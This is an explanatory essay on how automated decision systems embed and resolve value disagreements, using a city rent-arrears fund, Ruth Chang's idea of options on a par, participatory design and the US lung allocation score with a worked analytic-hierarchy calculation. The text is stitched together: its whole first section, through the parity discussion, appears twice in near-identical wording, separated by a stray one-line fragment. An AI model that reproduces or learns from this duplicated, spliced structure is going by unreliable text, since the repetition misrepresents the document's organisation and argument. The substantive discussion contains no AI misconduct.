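# How automated decision systems can handle disagreement about values

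## Where values enter an automated decision, and why people disagree about them

An automated decision system is software that uses rules, scores or learned models to make or significantly influence decisions about people. Banks use them to screen loan applicants, courts use them to estimate whether a defendant on bail will commit another crime, and public agencies use them to rank people for help or flag them for inspection. The operator is the organization that runs the system and is accountable for its decisions. The affected community is the people whose lives those decisions change, many of whom never use the software themselves.

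Operators and communities disagree about what these systems should aim at, and sometimes about whether they should exist. This is partly because people choose the aims. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) notes that the definition of an AI system adopted in 2019 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, refers to "human-defined objectives". The definition doesn't specify which humans define the objectives, or at what point in the work.

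### From measurement to use

Suppose a city has a fund that pays off rent arrears for households facing eviction. Each month, 1,000 households apply and the fund can pay for 200 grants. The housing office buys software that scores each household from 0 to 100 on its risk of losing its home within six months. The office then gives grants to the 200 households with the highest scores.

Dobbe, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making*, name four places where the builders of an automated decision system must make judgements that the data cannot settle. The earliest is measurement. Builders have to decide whether to record rent arrears in dollars or in months unpaid, and using dollars makes households in expensive flats look worse off. They might record illness with a tick box or on a five-point scale. Dobbe and colleagues cite Netflix, which replaced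 its star ratings with a simple "like". That made rating easier, but it also changed how the system represented viewers and what it recommended to them.

The builders next choose the type of model and its features, which are the quantities it uses to compute a score. Earlier stays in a homeless shelter may predict eviction quite well, but a family that slept on relatives' sofas instead will have a zero for that feature. A model that simply adds up points cannot account for job loss being worse for a single parent than for a couple with two incomes, unless a builder adds a term for that. Dobbe and colleagues describe this stage as compression and ask what information about a person the builders lose.

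The label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Our housing office uses court eviction orders because those are the records it has. But many tenants leave when the landlord's first letter arrives, before any hearing, and a model trained on court orders will treat people like them as safe. Police departments have the same problem when they use arrest records to predict crime. The label also determines the system's aim, because predicting who will lose a home is a different task from predicting whose home a grant would save.

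Values also enter through the objective, the quantity that training pushes up or down, because someone must decide how bad each kind of mistake is. A false positive is a grant to a household that would have kept its home anyway, and a false negative is a refusal to a household that then loses its home. Suppose a grant always works. If the office considers a lost home and a wasted grant equally bad, it should pay only where the risk exceeds 50 per cent. If it considers a lost home ten times worse, it should pay wherever the risk exceeds one in eleven, or about 9 per cent, because at that point ten times the chance of a lost home equals the chance of waste. Eviction records can't determine how much worse a lost home is. Someone must also choose a fairness measure at this stage, a statistic compared between groups to judge whether a system treats them equally. It can be impossible to satisfy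 several such measures together, as Amsterdam found with its welfare check.

The list of four ends with the objective, but the office still needs a threshold to turn scores into decisions. With 200 grants, the threshold is the score of the 200th-ranked household, so the city's budget sets it, not the careful reasoning about one in eleven. The office could move the threshold by paying half the arrears of 400 households, which would spread the money further but may rescue fewer households.

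The operator also has to decide what the score is for. In the chapter *Human in the Loop!*, the Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang compares the lighter use of such technology to working out a restaurant tip on a calculator, where the machine only informs the person's decision. An employer or a judge who receives a score can take it as final, ignore it, or do something in between. An override, a human decision that departs from the system's output in a single case, is possible only if the operator allows that discretion.

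People can object at any of these stages, and a change at one stage rarely answers an objection at another. A better threshold does not help a tenant who thinks court orders are the wrong label. Yet builders seldom let outsiders influence these stages. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) examined 80 research projects that used participatory methods to design AI systems. All 80 let participants shape the user interface, but only eight let them give input on the model and its features, the objective or the decision threshold.

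### How the decisions come back as data

So far the example runs from data to decision. Dobbe and colleagues add feedback from decisions to data. In their account, a decision maker acts on an environment, which includes the community, through decisions and interventions, and may update its model based on the observations and responses that result. When a police department predicts where crime will occur, the department is the decision maker and the city and its citizens are the environment. Officers patrol where past arrests cluster, they make more arrests there, and the new arrests go into the data. Surveillance of a neighbourhood can then keep growing regardless of its true crime rate.

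In the rent fund, the loop would probably work in the opposite direction. Households with long arrears and earlier shelter stays get grants, and most of them keep their homes. If the office retrains its model on those records without noting who received money, the model will predict that such households are fairly safe and give the next one a lower score. People also adapt to the scoring. A landlord who learns that a court filing raises a tenant's score has a reason to file early.

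Statistics from a single moment can therefore mislead. Dobbe and colleagues point out that two situations may have identical figures at a given moment yet call for opposite verdicts on fairness, and that telling them apart requires a model of causes or of change over time.

In one sense, "representing" the system and the community means modelling both inside the software. The objective expresses the operator's goals, constraints express its limits (200 grants a month, say, or a legal ban on using ethnicity), and another model represents what residents want. To build that last model, designers need a way to find out what people value (elicitation), such as asking them to choose between pairs of cases, and a rule for combining many people's judgements into one decision (aggregation). The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed a general version of this approach, in which a machine's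 only objective is to satisfy human preferences, which it is uncertain about at first and learns from behaviour. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz reply that behaviour is sometimes too sparse to learn from, and that watching people closely enough to fill the gap brings surveillance and manipulation.

The other, institutional meaning is giving the operator and the community a voice in the body that runs the system. Here an official who has to give reasons represents the housing office, and the tenants have seats, votes or a right of contestation, which is a way to challenge a decision or the system itself.

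The two meanings diverge when residents reject the scheme. A survey that asks how heavily arrears should count against the number of children gives them no way to answer that the city should cap rents instead. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz define dissent as feedback "that lies outside the distribution of previous inputs", and, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, treat it as the form of feedback particular to modern democracies. A preference model fitted to earlier answers is more or less bound to miss it. The institutional route is limited by volume, since a committee cannot read a thousand applications a month. One researcher whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed justified having participants train models to decide for them on the grounds that nobody can vote a hundred times a day.

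### Four things that can go wrong with the last grant

Suppose two households are waiting for the one remaining grant. Household A has a 60 per cent chance of losing its home, which a grant would cut to 50 per cent. Household B has a 30 per cent chance, which a grant would cut to 5 per cent. A is in more danger, but B would benefit more, because the grant would reduce its risk by 25 percentage points rather than 10.

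A value conflict is a clash between aims that cannot all be fully met. The fund faces one because it cannot both put the people in most danger first and prevent as many evictions as possible. The conflict may arise between a tenants' association and the city treasurer, or within a single caseworker.

Empirical uncertainty means not knowing the facts or what a decision will cause. For example, B's improvement might really be 8 points, with the estimate of 25 based on a few unusual cases. B would then have the weaker claim on both counts, and the disagreement would disappear. A trial or better records could show which figure is right.

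Now suppose the figures are exact and the caseworker still hesitates. She thinks people in the worst position probably have a special claim, but she is even less sure how many prevented evictions that claim is worth. This is value uncertainty, which means not knowing which values or moral views are right, or how much each should count. Describing her hesitation this way assumes that there is an answer she has not reached.

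Value indeterminacy means that there is no settled standard to discover, so people have to make one. For example, the city's ordinance might direct the fund to "households in greatest need". If no law, custom or earlier agreement establishes whether need means danger or capacity to benefit, studying the ordinance more closely will not settle the question. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz make nearly the same distinction. They use "normative uncertainty" for unknown features that a system must learn to behave optimally, and "normative indeterminacy" for a lack of prior standards or consensus, which leaves the system's specification incomplete.

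An operator should respond to uncertainty about values by learning more, but indeterminacy requires it to make a decision. An office that mistakes indeterminacy for uncertainty will run a survey, fit a weight to the answers, and announce that it has measured the community's values, when the survey's wording partly created them. People can also disagree about which of the two an operator faces. In *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, Tech Policy Press discusses whether scarce medical resources should go to the worst off or to those who would gain most, and doubts that there is always an objective answer.

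Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, observe that people who agree on principles tend to disagree once they have to apply them. Nearly everyone favours privacy, and most would presumably give up some of it for a life-saving treatment, but they differ on how much. Those who care most about total wellbeing will choose differently from those who care most about equality. Age, culture and the strength of a country's welfare state probably affect the answer too. Whittlestone and Clarke expect that in most cases debate will not remove such differences, but they argue that a decision some people will always dislike can still be legitimate if it is open to public scrutiny, revision and appeal. They concede that people may reasonably disagree about procedures too, though they hope, but do not show, that this happens less often.

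### Options on a par

Engineers would usually allocate the last grant using a weighted sum, in which danger has a weight *w* and benefit has the weight 1 − *w*. Household A then scores 60*w* + 10(1 − *w*) and household B scores 30*w* + 25(1 − *w*), so A comes first when *w* is more than one third and B comes first when it is less. Better data would make the danger and benefit figures more accurate but would not determine *w*.

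Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes work by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues on how far a donated liver should travel. They simulated hundreds of possible rules on historical American data and recorded total deaths, regional differences in access and transport distance for each. They could then discard every rule that another rule beat on all three measures. Switching between the remaining rules meant improving one measure while worsening at least one other, and the researchers left the choice among them to the policy community.

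The caseworker may not have an exact weight, even one she has not yet noticed. Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) supports this view with what she calls the Small Improvement Argument. Suppose the caseworker judges that neither household has the better claim. If the two claims were exactly equal, the slightest improvement to one would make it the better claim. Now suppose the grant would cut B's risk by 26 points instead of 25. B's claim is stronger than before, yet she may still reasonably judge that it does not beat A's. In that case the two claims were never equal. At a weight of exactly one third, the formula treats the original claims as equal and puts B ahead once the extra point is added, so it does not describe her judgement.

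A sceptic will answer that the person choosing is merely unsure which option is better. Chang responds with a case where ignorance is hard to claim, a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie by how good each tastes to you now. You are the authority on how they taste to you. You may find neither tastier, add whipped cream to the pie, agree that the pie has improved, and still find neither tastier.

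Chang concludes that two things can compare in ways other than "better", "worse" and "equally good". Two options are on a par when they have a real difference in value that favours neither. They are very different in kind but in the same range of overall value, as a career in law and a career in philosophy might be for the same person. Options on a par are still comparable. Parity is also different from lacking a common unit, since we can often rank things without one. For example, a lifetime's achievement plainly does more for a life than a slice of pie.

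Wang explains that any single score presupposes what decision theorists call completeness, the condition that for every pair of options, one is better or the two are equal. A single score therefore cannot represent parity, where neither is true. Another technique keeps every option that no other option beats on all counts. This does not detect parity either, because it also keeps pairs in which one option is obviously better overall but loses on some trivial measure.

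The *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, reports Chang's view that people facing a hard choice can commit to an option, and so make it the one they have most reason to choose, or they can drift into it. A machine might predict the commitment, but on this view predicting it does not amount to making it. Chang is now trying to turn the idea into a design. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a recruitment system that flags a hard choice between candidates and hands it to the hiring committee, whose decision then shapes the algorithm for later cases. The project lasts one year and uses simplified toy models, so it cannot yet show whether a busy committee would think carefully about a flagged choice or treat it as a formality.

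Another of Chang's arguments for parity moves by small steps from a pair of things that we can clearly compare to a pair that seems beyond comparison, on the ground that no small step could destroy comparability. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that this is most plausibly the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain at a time never seems to turn a heap into something else. The objection does not affect the Small Improvement Argument, but that argument alone shows only that none of the three ordinary relations holds. Some philosophers attribute this to vagueness or indeterminacy rather than parity, and Wang notes that a minority think hard choices are hard only because we are ignorant.

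I doubt an operator needs to wait for the outcome.

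## Where values enter an automated decision, and why people disagree about them

An automated decision system is software that uses rules, scores or learned models to make decisions about people, or to significantly influence them. Banks use these systems to screen loan applicants, courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime while on bail, and public agencies use them to rank people for help or flag them for inspection. The operator is the organization that runs the system and is responsible for its decisions. The affected community is the people whose lives those decisions change, many of whom never use the software.

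Operators and communities disagree about what automated decision systems should aim at, and sometimes about whether they should exist. This is partly because people set the aims. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) notes that in 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a definition of an AI system that refers to "human-defined objectives". The definition does not specify which humans define the objectives, or at what point in the work.

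### From measurement to use

Suppose a city has a fund that pays off rent arrears for households facing eviction. A thousand households apply each month, and the money covers 200 grants. The housing office buys software that scores each household from 0 to 100 for its risk of losing its home within six months. The office then gives grants to the 200 households with the highest scores.

*A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (Dobbe, Dean and colleagues, 2018) identifies four places where the builders of such a system make judgements that the data alone do not determine. The earliest is measurement. Builders have to decide whether to record arrears in dollars or in months of unpaid rent, and the dollar figure makes households in expensive flats look worse off. They might record illness with a tick box or on a five-point scale. The paper gives the example of Netflix, which replaced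 its star ratings with a "like". That may have made rating easier, but it also changed how the system represented viewers and what it recommended to them.

The builders next choose the features, which are the quantities the model uses to compute its score, and the type of model. Earlier stays in a homeless shelter may predict eviction quite well, but a family that slept on relatives' sofas instead will have a zero for that feature. A model that only adds up points cannot account for job loss being worse for a single parent than for a couple with two incomes, unless a builder adds a term for it. Dobbe and colleagues describe this stage as compression and ask what information about a person is lost.

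The label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. The housing office uses court eviction orders because those are the records it has. But many tenants leave when the landlord's first letter arrives, long before any hearing, and a model trained on court orders will treat people like them as being at low risk of losing their homes. Police departments have the same problem when they use arrest records to predict crime. The label also determines the system's aim, because predicting who will lose a home is a different task from predicting whose home a grant would save.

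Values also enter through the objective, the quantity that training pushes up or down, because someone must decide how bad each kind of mistake is. A false positive gives a grant to a household that would have kept its home anyway, and a false negative refuses one to a household that then loses its home. Assuming for simplicity that a grant always works, an office that counts a lost home as no worse than a wasted grant should pay only where the risk of losing the home exceeds 50 per cent. If it counts a lost home as ten times worse, it should pay wherever the risk exceeds one in eleven, or about 9 per cent, because at that point ten times the chance of a lost home equals the chance of waste. Eviction records cannot determine how much worse a lost home is, however many the office collects. Someone must also choose a fairness measure at this stage, a statistic that auditors compare between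 groups to judge whether a system treats them equally. Several such measures can be impossible to satisfy together, as Amsterdam found with its welfare check.

The list of four ends with the objective, but the office still needs a threshold before it can apply the score to anyone. With 200 grants, the threshold falls at the 200th household, so the city's budget sets it rather than the reasoning about one in eleven. The office could move the threshold by paying half the arrears of 400 households, which would spread the money further but may rescue fewer of them.

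The operator also has to decide what the score is for. In her chapter *Human in the Loop!*, the Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang compares the lighter use of such technology, in which a person makes the decision using the machine's information, to working out a restaurant tip on a calculator. An employer or a judge who receives a score can take it as final, ignore it, or do something in between. An override, a human decision that departs from the system's output in a single case, is possible only if the operator allows that discretion.

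People can object at any of these stages, and a change at one stage rarely answers an objection at another. For example, a better threshold does not address the objection of a tenant who thinks court orders are the wrong label. Builders seldom give outsiders a say in these stages. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) examined 80 research projects that used participatory methods to design AI systems. All 80 let participants shape the user interface, but only eight let them give input on the model and its features, the objective or the decision threshold.

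### How decisions come back as data

So far the example runs in one direction, from data to decision. Dobbe, Dean and colleagues add feedback. They describe a decision maker that acts on an environment, observes how it responds, and may update its model as a result. When a police department predicts where crime will occur, the department is the decision maker and the city and its citizens are the environment. Officers patrol where past arrests cluster, they make more arrests there, and the new arrests go into the data. Surveillance of a neighbourhood can then keep growing regardless of its true crime rate.

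In the rent fund, the feedback loop would probably work in the opposite direction. Households with long arrears and earlier shelter stays get grants, and most of them keep their homes. If the office retrains its model on those records without accounting for who received grants, the model will associate those traits with fairly low risk and give the next such household a lower score. People also adapt to the scoring. A landlord who learns that a court filing raises a tenant's score has a reason to file early.

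Statistics from a single moment can therefore mislead. Dobbe and colleagues point out that two situations with identical figures may warrant quite different judgments about fairness, and that only a model of causes or of change over time can distinguish them.

"Representing" the system and the community can mean two things. One is to model both inside the software. The objective expresses the operator's goals, constraints express its limits (200 grants a month, say, or a legal ban on using ethnicity), and a separate model represents what residents want. To build that model, designers need elicitation, a procedure for finding out what people value, such as asking them to choose between pairs of cases. They also need aggregation, a rule that turns many people's judgements into one decision. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed a general version of this, in which a machine's only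 objective is to satisfy human preferences, which it is uncertain about at first and learns from behaviour. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz reply that behaviour is sometimes too sparse to learn from, and that watching people more closely raises worries about surveillance and manipulation.

In the other, institutional meaning, the operator and the community have a voice in the body that runs the system. Here the housing office has the role of an official who must give reasons, and the tenants have seats, votes or a right of contestation, meaning a channel for challenging a decision or the system itself.

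Modelling residents' preferences falls short of hearing from them when they reject the scheme itself. A survey that asks how heavily arrears should count against the number of children gives them no way to answer that the city ought to cap rents instead. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz define dissent as feedback "that lies outside the distribution of previous inputs", and, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, treat it as the form of feedback particular to modern democracies. A preference model fitted to earlier answers will almost inevitably miss it. The institutional route is limited by volume, since a committee cannot read a thousand applications a month. One researcher whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed similarly explained that participants train models to decide in their place because nobody can vote a hundred times a day.

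### Conflict, uncertainty and indeterminacy

Suppose two households are waiting for the one remaining grant. Household A has a 60 per cent chance of losing its home, and the grant would cut that to 50 per cent. Household B has a 30 per cent chance, and the grant would cut it to 5 per cent. A is in more danger, but the grant would reduce B's risk more, by 25 percentage points, compared with 10 for A.

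The fund cannot both put the people in most danger first and prevent as many evictions as possible. This is a value conflict, a clash between aims that nobody can fully meet together. A tenants' association and the city treasurer may disagree about which aim should come first, or a single caseworker may feel torn between the two.

Empirical uncertainty means not knowing the facts or what a decision will cause. For example, B's improvement might be 8 points, and the estimate of 25 might have come from a few unusual cases. B would then have the weaker claim on both counts, and the disagreement would disappear. A trial or better records could show whether this is so.

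Now suppose the figures are exact and the caseworker still hesitates. She thinks people in the worst position probably have a special claim, but she is even less sure how many prevented evictions that claim is worth. This is value uncertainty, which means not knowing which values or moral views are right, or how much each should count. Calling it uncertainty assumes that there is an answer she has not reached.

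Value indeterminacy means that no settled standard exists, so someone has to make one. For example, the city's ordinance might direct the fund to "households in greatest need". If no law, custom or earlier agreement establishes whether need means danger or capacity to benefit, studying the ordinance more closely will not settle the question. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz make nearly the same distinction. They use "normative uncertainty" for unknown features that a system must learn to behave optimally, and "normative indeterminacy" for a lack of prior standards or consensus, which leaves the system's specification incomplete.

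An operator that is uncertain about values should try to learn more, but one facing indeterminacy has to decide, because there is no settled answer to find. An office that mistakes indeterminacy for uncertainty will run a survey, fit a weight to the answers, and announce that it has measured the community's values, when the survey's wording partly created them. People can also disagree about which of the two they are facing. *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, published by Tech Policy Press, discusses whether scarce medical resources should go to the worst off or to those who would gain most, and expresses doubt that there is always an objective answer.

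Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, observe that agreement on principles is hard to maintain once people apply them. Nearly everyone favours privacy, and most would presumably give up some of it for a life-saving treatment, but they disagree about how much. Those who care most about total wellbeing will choose differently from those who care most about equality. Age, culture and the strength of a country's welfare state probably affect the answer too. Whittlestone and Clarke expect that in most cases debate will not remove such differences entirely, so they turn to process. They argue that a decision some people will always dislike can still be legitimate if it is open to public scrutiny, revision and appeal. They concede that people may reasonably disagree about procedures too, but think this happens less often, which is more a hope than a finding.

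### Options on a par

Engineers would usually decide who gets the last grant with a weighted sum. If danger has weight *w* and benefit has weight 1 − *w*, household A scores 60*w* + 10(1 − *w*) and household B scores 30*w* + 25(1 − *w*). A comes first when *w* is more than one third, and B when it is less. Better data would make the four danger and benefit scores more accurate but would not determine *w*.

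Real policy studies reach the same point. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes work by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues on how far a donated liver should travel. They simulated hundreds of possible rules on historical American data and recorded total deaths, transport distance and regional differences in access for each. They then discarded every rule that another rule beat on every measure. Among the remaining rules, improving one measure meant worsening another, and the researchers left that choice to the policy community.

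The Small Improvement Argument, given in Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017), is a reason to doubt that the caseworker has a weight she has not yet noticed. Suppose she judges that neither household has the better claim. If the two claims were exactly equal, the slightest improvement to one would make it the better claim. Now suppose the grant would cut B's risk by 26 points instead of 25. B's claim is stronger than before, yet she may still reasonably judge that it does not beat A's. In that case the two claims were never equal. At a weight of exactly one third, the formula does treat them as equal and puts B ahead when the extra point is added, so it does not describe her judgement.

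A sceptic will say the chooser is merely unsure, so Chang uses a case where ignorance is hard to claim. A diner chooses between lemon sorbet and apple pie by how good each tastes to her at that moment, and she is the authority on that. She may find neither tastier than the other, add whipped cream to the pie, agree that the pie has improved, and still find neither tastier.

Chang concludes that two things can compare in ways other than "better", "worse" and "equally good". They can also be on a par, which means that they are comparable and really do differ in value, but the difference favours neither. Such options are very different in kind but close in overall value, as a career in law and a career in philosophy might be for the same person. Lacking a common unit of value does not put two things on a par, because people can often rank things without one, as when they judge that a lifetime's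 achievement plainly does more for a life than a slice of pie.

Parity is hard for software to detect. Wang explains that any single score presupposes what decision theorists call completeness, the condition that for every pair of options, one is better or the two are equal. The method in the liver study sets aside only options that are worse on every measure. It does not detect parity either, because it also keeps both options when one is clearly better overall but worse on some trivial measure.

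*Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, reports Chang's view that a person facing a hard choice can commit to an option, and so make it the one they have most reason to choose, or can drift into it. On this view, predicting a commitment, which a machine might do, is not the same as making it. Chang is now trying to turn the idea into a design. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a recruitment system that flags a hard choice between candidates and hands it to the hiring committee, whose decision then shapes the algorithm for later cases. The project lasts one year and uses toy models, so it is far from showing whether a busy committee would think carefully about a flagged choice or treat the flag as a formality.

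Another of Chang's arguments for parity moves by small steps from a pair of things that people can clearly compare to a pair that seems beyond comparison, on the ground that no small step could destroy comparability. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that this is most plausibly a version of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain at a time seems never to turn a heap into something else. The objection doesn't affect the Small Improvement Argument, but that argument alone shows only that the three ordinary relations fail. Some philosophers attribute the failure to indeterminacy, and a minority, Wang notes, hold that hard choices are hard only because the chooser is ignorant.

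An operator hardly needs to wait for this debate to be settled, because on every one of these accounts the eviction records don't contain the weight *w*, even if, as the minority believes, a correct weight exists. The one practical difference is whether the operator may toss a coin. Chang holds that uncertainty, incomparability and indeterminacy all permit it, as far as the options themselves go, and that parity never does. On her view, a city that drew lots between A and B would be acting properly if its standard were indeterminate, but avoiding a decision if the two claims were on a par.

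Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz extend this idea from one person's choice to groups whose members have different interests and unequal power. In such groups, a hard choice becomes political because some people's commitment will bind others who would have chosen differently.

### Who takes part

Designers had ways of involving other people in their work well before machine learning. Participatory design grew out of projects between researchers and Scandinavian trade unions in the 1970s, when workers feared that computers would replace them or strip their jobs of skill. It relies on mutual learning, in which designers study how people work now and those people learn what the technology could do (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025, *Participatory AI*). Value sensitive design, which goes back to the computer scientist Batya Friedman in the 1990s, asks designers to identify the values of everyone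 a technology affects, directly or indirectly, and to take those values into account when they build it. The two overlap a good deal, but participatory design sets out to challenge who holds power, whereas a designer could practise value sensitive design conscientiously and still make every decision.

The standard measure of that difference comes from urban planning. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), which drew on Arnstein's experience as an adviser to the American government's Model Cities programme, sorts participation into eight rungs by how much power citizens have over the result. The bottom two (manipulation and therapy) are not participation at all. The next three (informing, consultation and placation) are tokenism, because people may hear and speak but officials keep the right to decide. Arnstein wrote that consultation that stops at surveys and hearings "remains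 just a window-dressing ritual". The top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control) give citizens real power.

Surveys repeatedly found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of the women had answered without knowing what else was possible. Arnstein suggests they might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that a free health insurance plan was an option. Eliciting preferences through paired comparisons has the same limit, since people can choose only among the options the designer included. Arnstein also describes a successful consultation in Denver. Planners assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education, but the residents explained that those shops gave credit and cashed their cheques. The two sides agreed to create credit institutions instead. Consultation can therefore change a plan when officials are willing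 to listen, but it does not oblige them to.

Arnstein admitted that the ladder treats citizens and officials as two unified groups, although people within each group disagree. This is a serious gap for automated decisions, because the ladder measures how much power tenants have over the rent fund but doesn't show how to decide when half of them favour household A and half favour household B.

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, extended the complaint about empty ritual to AI, calling the problem "participation-washing". They note that when cities require workshops before approving a building project, these can become a performance, with experts ignoring the workshops' recommendations. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, describe how British colonial administrators in the 1920s ruled parts of Africa through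 local chiefs and used the appearance of participation to claim legitimacy. Birhane and colleagues want participation in AI to grow, but they worry that companies will co-opt it or that it will substitute for democratic government and regulation.

The counts give them some support. In the survey by Delgado and colleagues, 68 of the 80 projects asked people for their preferences or values, and 57 of those 68 engaged them only once. None let participants rule out AI as a solution, though this is partly because the sample contained only AI projects. Elmqvist and colleagues cite a separate 2023 review by Corbett and colleagues, which placed most participatory AI research on the ladder's informing and consulting rungs. According to *The urban right to AI* (2026), many initiatives still consist of user surveys, one-off consultations or transparency reports, with no enforceable right to influence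 anything. They lack binding input, meaning community input that the operator must follow or may reject only by a set procedure.

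## Lung allocation in the United States: turning a community's priorities into weights

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) manages the waiting lists for donated organs in the United States. When a donor's lungs become available, the OPTN's software ranks the patients who could receive them, and a regional procurement organisation offers the lungs to those patients' hospitals in that order. Since March 2023 a patient's rank has depended on one number, the Composite Allocation Score. The OPTN asked patients, doctors and members of the public to help choose the weights in that score. In November 2025 its Board of Directors changed the weights against the advice of its own lung specialists.

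### From tiers to a single score

Until 2005, lungs went largely to whoever had waited longest. The OPTN then introduced the Lung Allocation Score, which combined predictions of how a candidate would fare over the next year without a transplant (urgency) and in the first year after one (survival). Urgency counted twice as much as survival.

Rules about age, blood type and distance first sorted candidates into classes, and that score ranked them only within each class. Everyone in a higher class came before everyone in a lower one. From late 2017, the nearest class included hospitals within 250 nautical miles of the donor, so a very sick candidate 251 nautical miles away could wait behind a much healthier one 249 nautical miles away.

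The composite score abolished the tiers. Each candidate has a rating between 0 and 1 on every attribute, and the score is the weighted sum of those ratings. With the original weights, which the OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* sets out, the sum is:

score = 25 × urgency + 25 × survival + 15 × biology + 25 × access + 10 × efficiency

Survival now means expected survival over five years. Candidates get biology points if their blood type, antibodies or height rule out many donors. For access, patients under 18 get 20 points and people who once donated an organ get 5. The efficiency score falls as the distance between the donor's hospital and the candidate's increases. A candidate rated 0.6 for urgency gets 15 urgency points. An extra mile lowers a candidate's score by a fraction of a point, where it might once have dropped them a whole tier.

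Lung allocation uses the same kind of weighted sum as the rent fund, but with five weights to determine instead of one. Federal regulations require allocation rules to rest on sound medical judgement and avoid wasting organs. The rules may not depend on where a candidate lives except as far as those other aims require. Within these limits, the OPTN had to decide how much weight to give each attribute.

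### How comparisons become weights

The OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process, a method that the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. A designer arranges the aims in a hierarchy, with broad goals at the top and measurable attributes below. Each participant then compares the attributes two at a time, picks the more important one, and rates the difference on a scale where 1 means equal, 3 moderate, 5 strong, and 9 extreme. This is easier than deciding offhand how many points out of 100 an attribute such as urgency deserves, which few people can do.

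Suppose a participant compares urgency, survival and distance. She judges urgency to be three times as important as survival and five times as important as distance, and survival to be twice as important as distance. Her answers fill a table in which each cell gives the importance of the row's attribute relative to the column's. The cells below the diagonal are the reciprocals of those above it.

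| | Urgency | Survival | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Survival | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| Distance | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 |

To get the weights, an analyst can multiply the three numbers in each row and take the cube root. The products are 15 for urgency, 2/3 for survival and 1/10 for distance, and their cube roots are 2.47, 0.87 and 0.46. Dividing each root by their total, 3.80, gives weights of about 0.65, 0.23 and 0.12. Saaty's procedure uses the principal eigenvector of the table, which gives exactly the same weights when there are three attributes.

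Her answers are slightly inconsistent. If urgency matters three times as much as survival, and survival twice as much as distance, then urgency should matter six times as much as distance, but she said five. Saaty's consistency check measures the size of such gaps. The analyst multiplies each cell in a row by the weight of its column and adds the results, which for urgency gives 0.6483 + 3 × 0.2297 + 5 × 0.1220 = 1.947. Dividing that by urgency's weight gives about 3.004, and the other two rows give the same figure. Consistent answers would give exactly 3, the number of attributes.

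Dividing the excess, 0.004, by one less than the number of attributes gives a consistency index of 0.002. Tables of this size filled in at random have an average index of about 0.58, so her consistency ratio is 0.002/0.58, or roughly 0.003. By convention, any ratio below 0.1 is acceptable. If she had called urgency and distance equally important and kept her other answers, the ratio would have been about 0.32, and the analyst would have asked her to reconsider.

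The check catches careless answers, but a participant who has misunderstood what "survival" means can still pass it perfectly. It also depends on the assumption that words can be converted into ratios. A participant who reports a "strong" preference may not value one factor five times as much as the other, and a scale from 1 to 5 would have given her different weights.

To combine many participants, analysts usually take the geometric mean of their answers in each cell. If one person rates urgency over survival at 9 and another rates survival over urgency at 9, the table holds a 9 and a ninth, and the mean is 1. The group then gives the two attributes equal weight although nobody in it thinks they are equal. (Voting, which the Pittsburgh food donation project used, handles such splits differently.)

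### The 2020 exercise

The OPTN put the comparisons online from August to early October 2020, and 196 people answered. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) describes the results. Participants compared six attributes in pairs: urgency, survival, biology, age under 18, past living donation and placement efficiency. A further question about travel brought the total to sixteen comparisons. The average participant spent eight minutes on the exercise, or about half a minute per comparison.

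Transplant hospital professionals made up 44 per cent of the participants and patients 31 per cent, a larger share of patients than usually comments on the OPTN's proposals. According to the Lung Committee's meeting summary (OPTN, 2020), two thirds of the 57 people counted as patients were transplant recipients or their relatives, and only 17 per cent, about ten people, were candidates on the waiting list or their relatives. The recipients had all lived long enough to get lungs, and people who had died waiting could not take part. Many of the patients came from around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to join.

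When asked about geography, staff of UNOS, the contractor that ran the network, said that informed participation mattered more than a very large sample. This is reasonable for collecting arguments but less so for calculating an average. Alcorn warned the committee that the exercise was not a public opinion survey.

Urgency counted for 67 per cent of the old score and survival for 33 per cent. Every group gave survival more weight than that. Transplant hospital professionals stayed closest to the old split, at 56 per cent urgency to 44 per cent survival, while the general public nearly reversed it, at 36 to 64. The general public made up only 5 per cent of participants, about ten people, so their result is weak evidence that laypeople and doctors want opposite things, although it has attracted notice for suggesting this.

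Differences on other attributes seem to follow from people's work. Procurement staff ranked past living donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. The committee's staff suggested that this came from experience with kidneys, where living donors already have priority. Procurement staff also cared more than any other group about efficient placement, which is their job. Transplant hospital professionals were the only group to rank urgency first. Every group ranked priority for children in the top half of its list.

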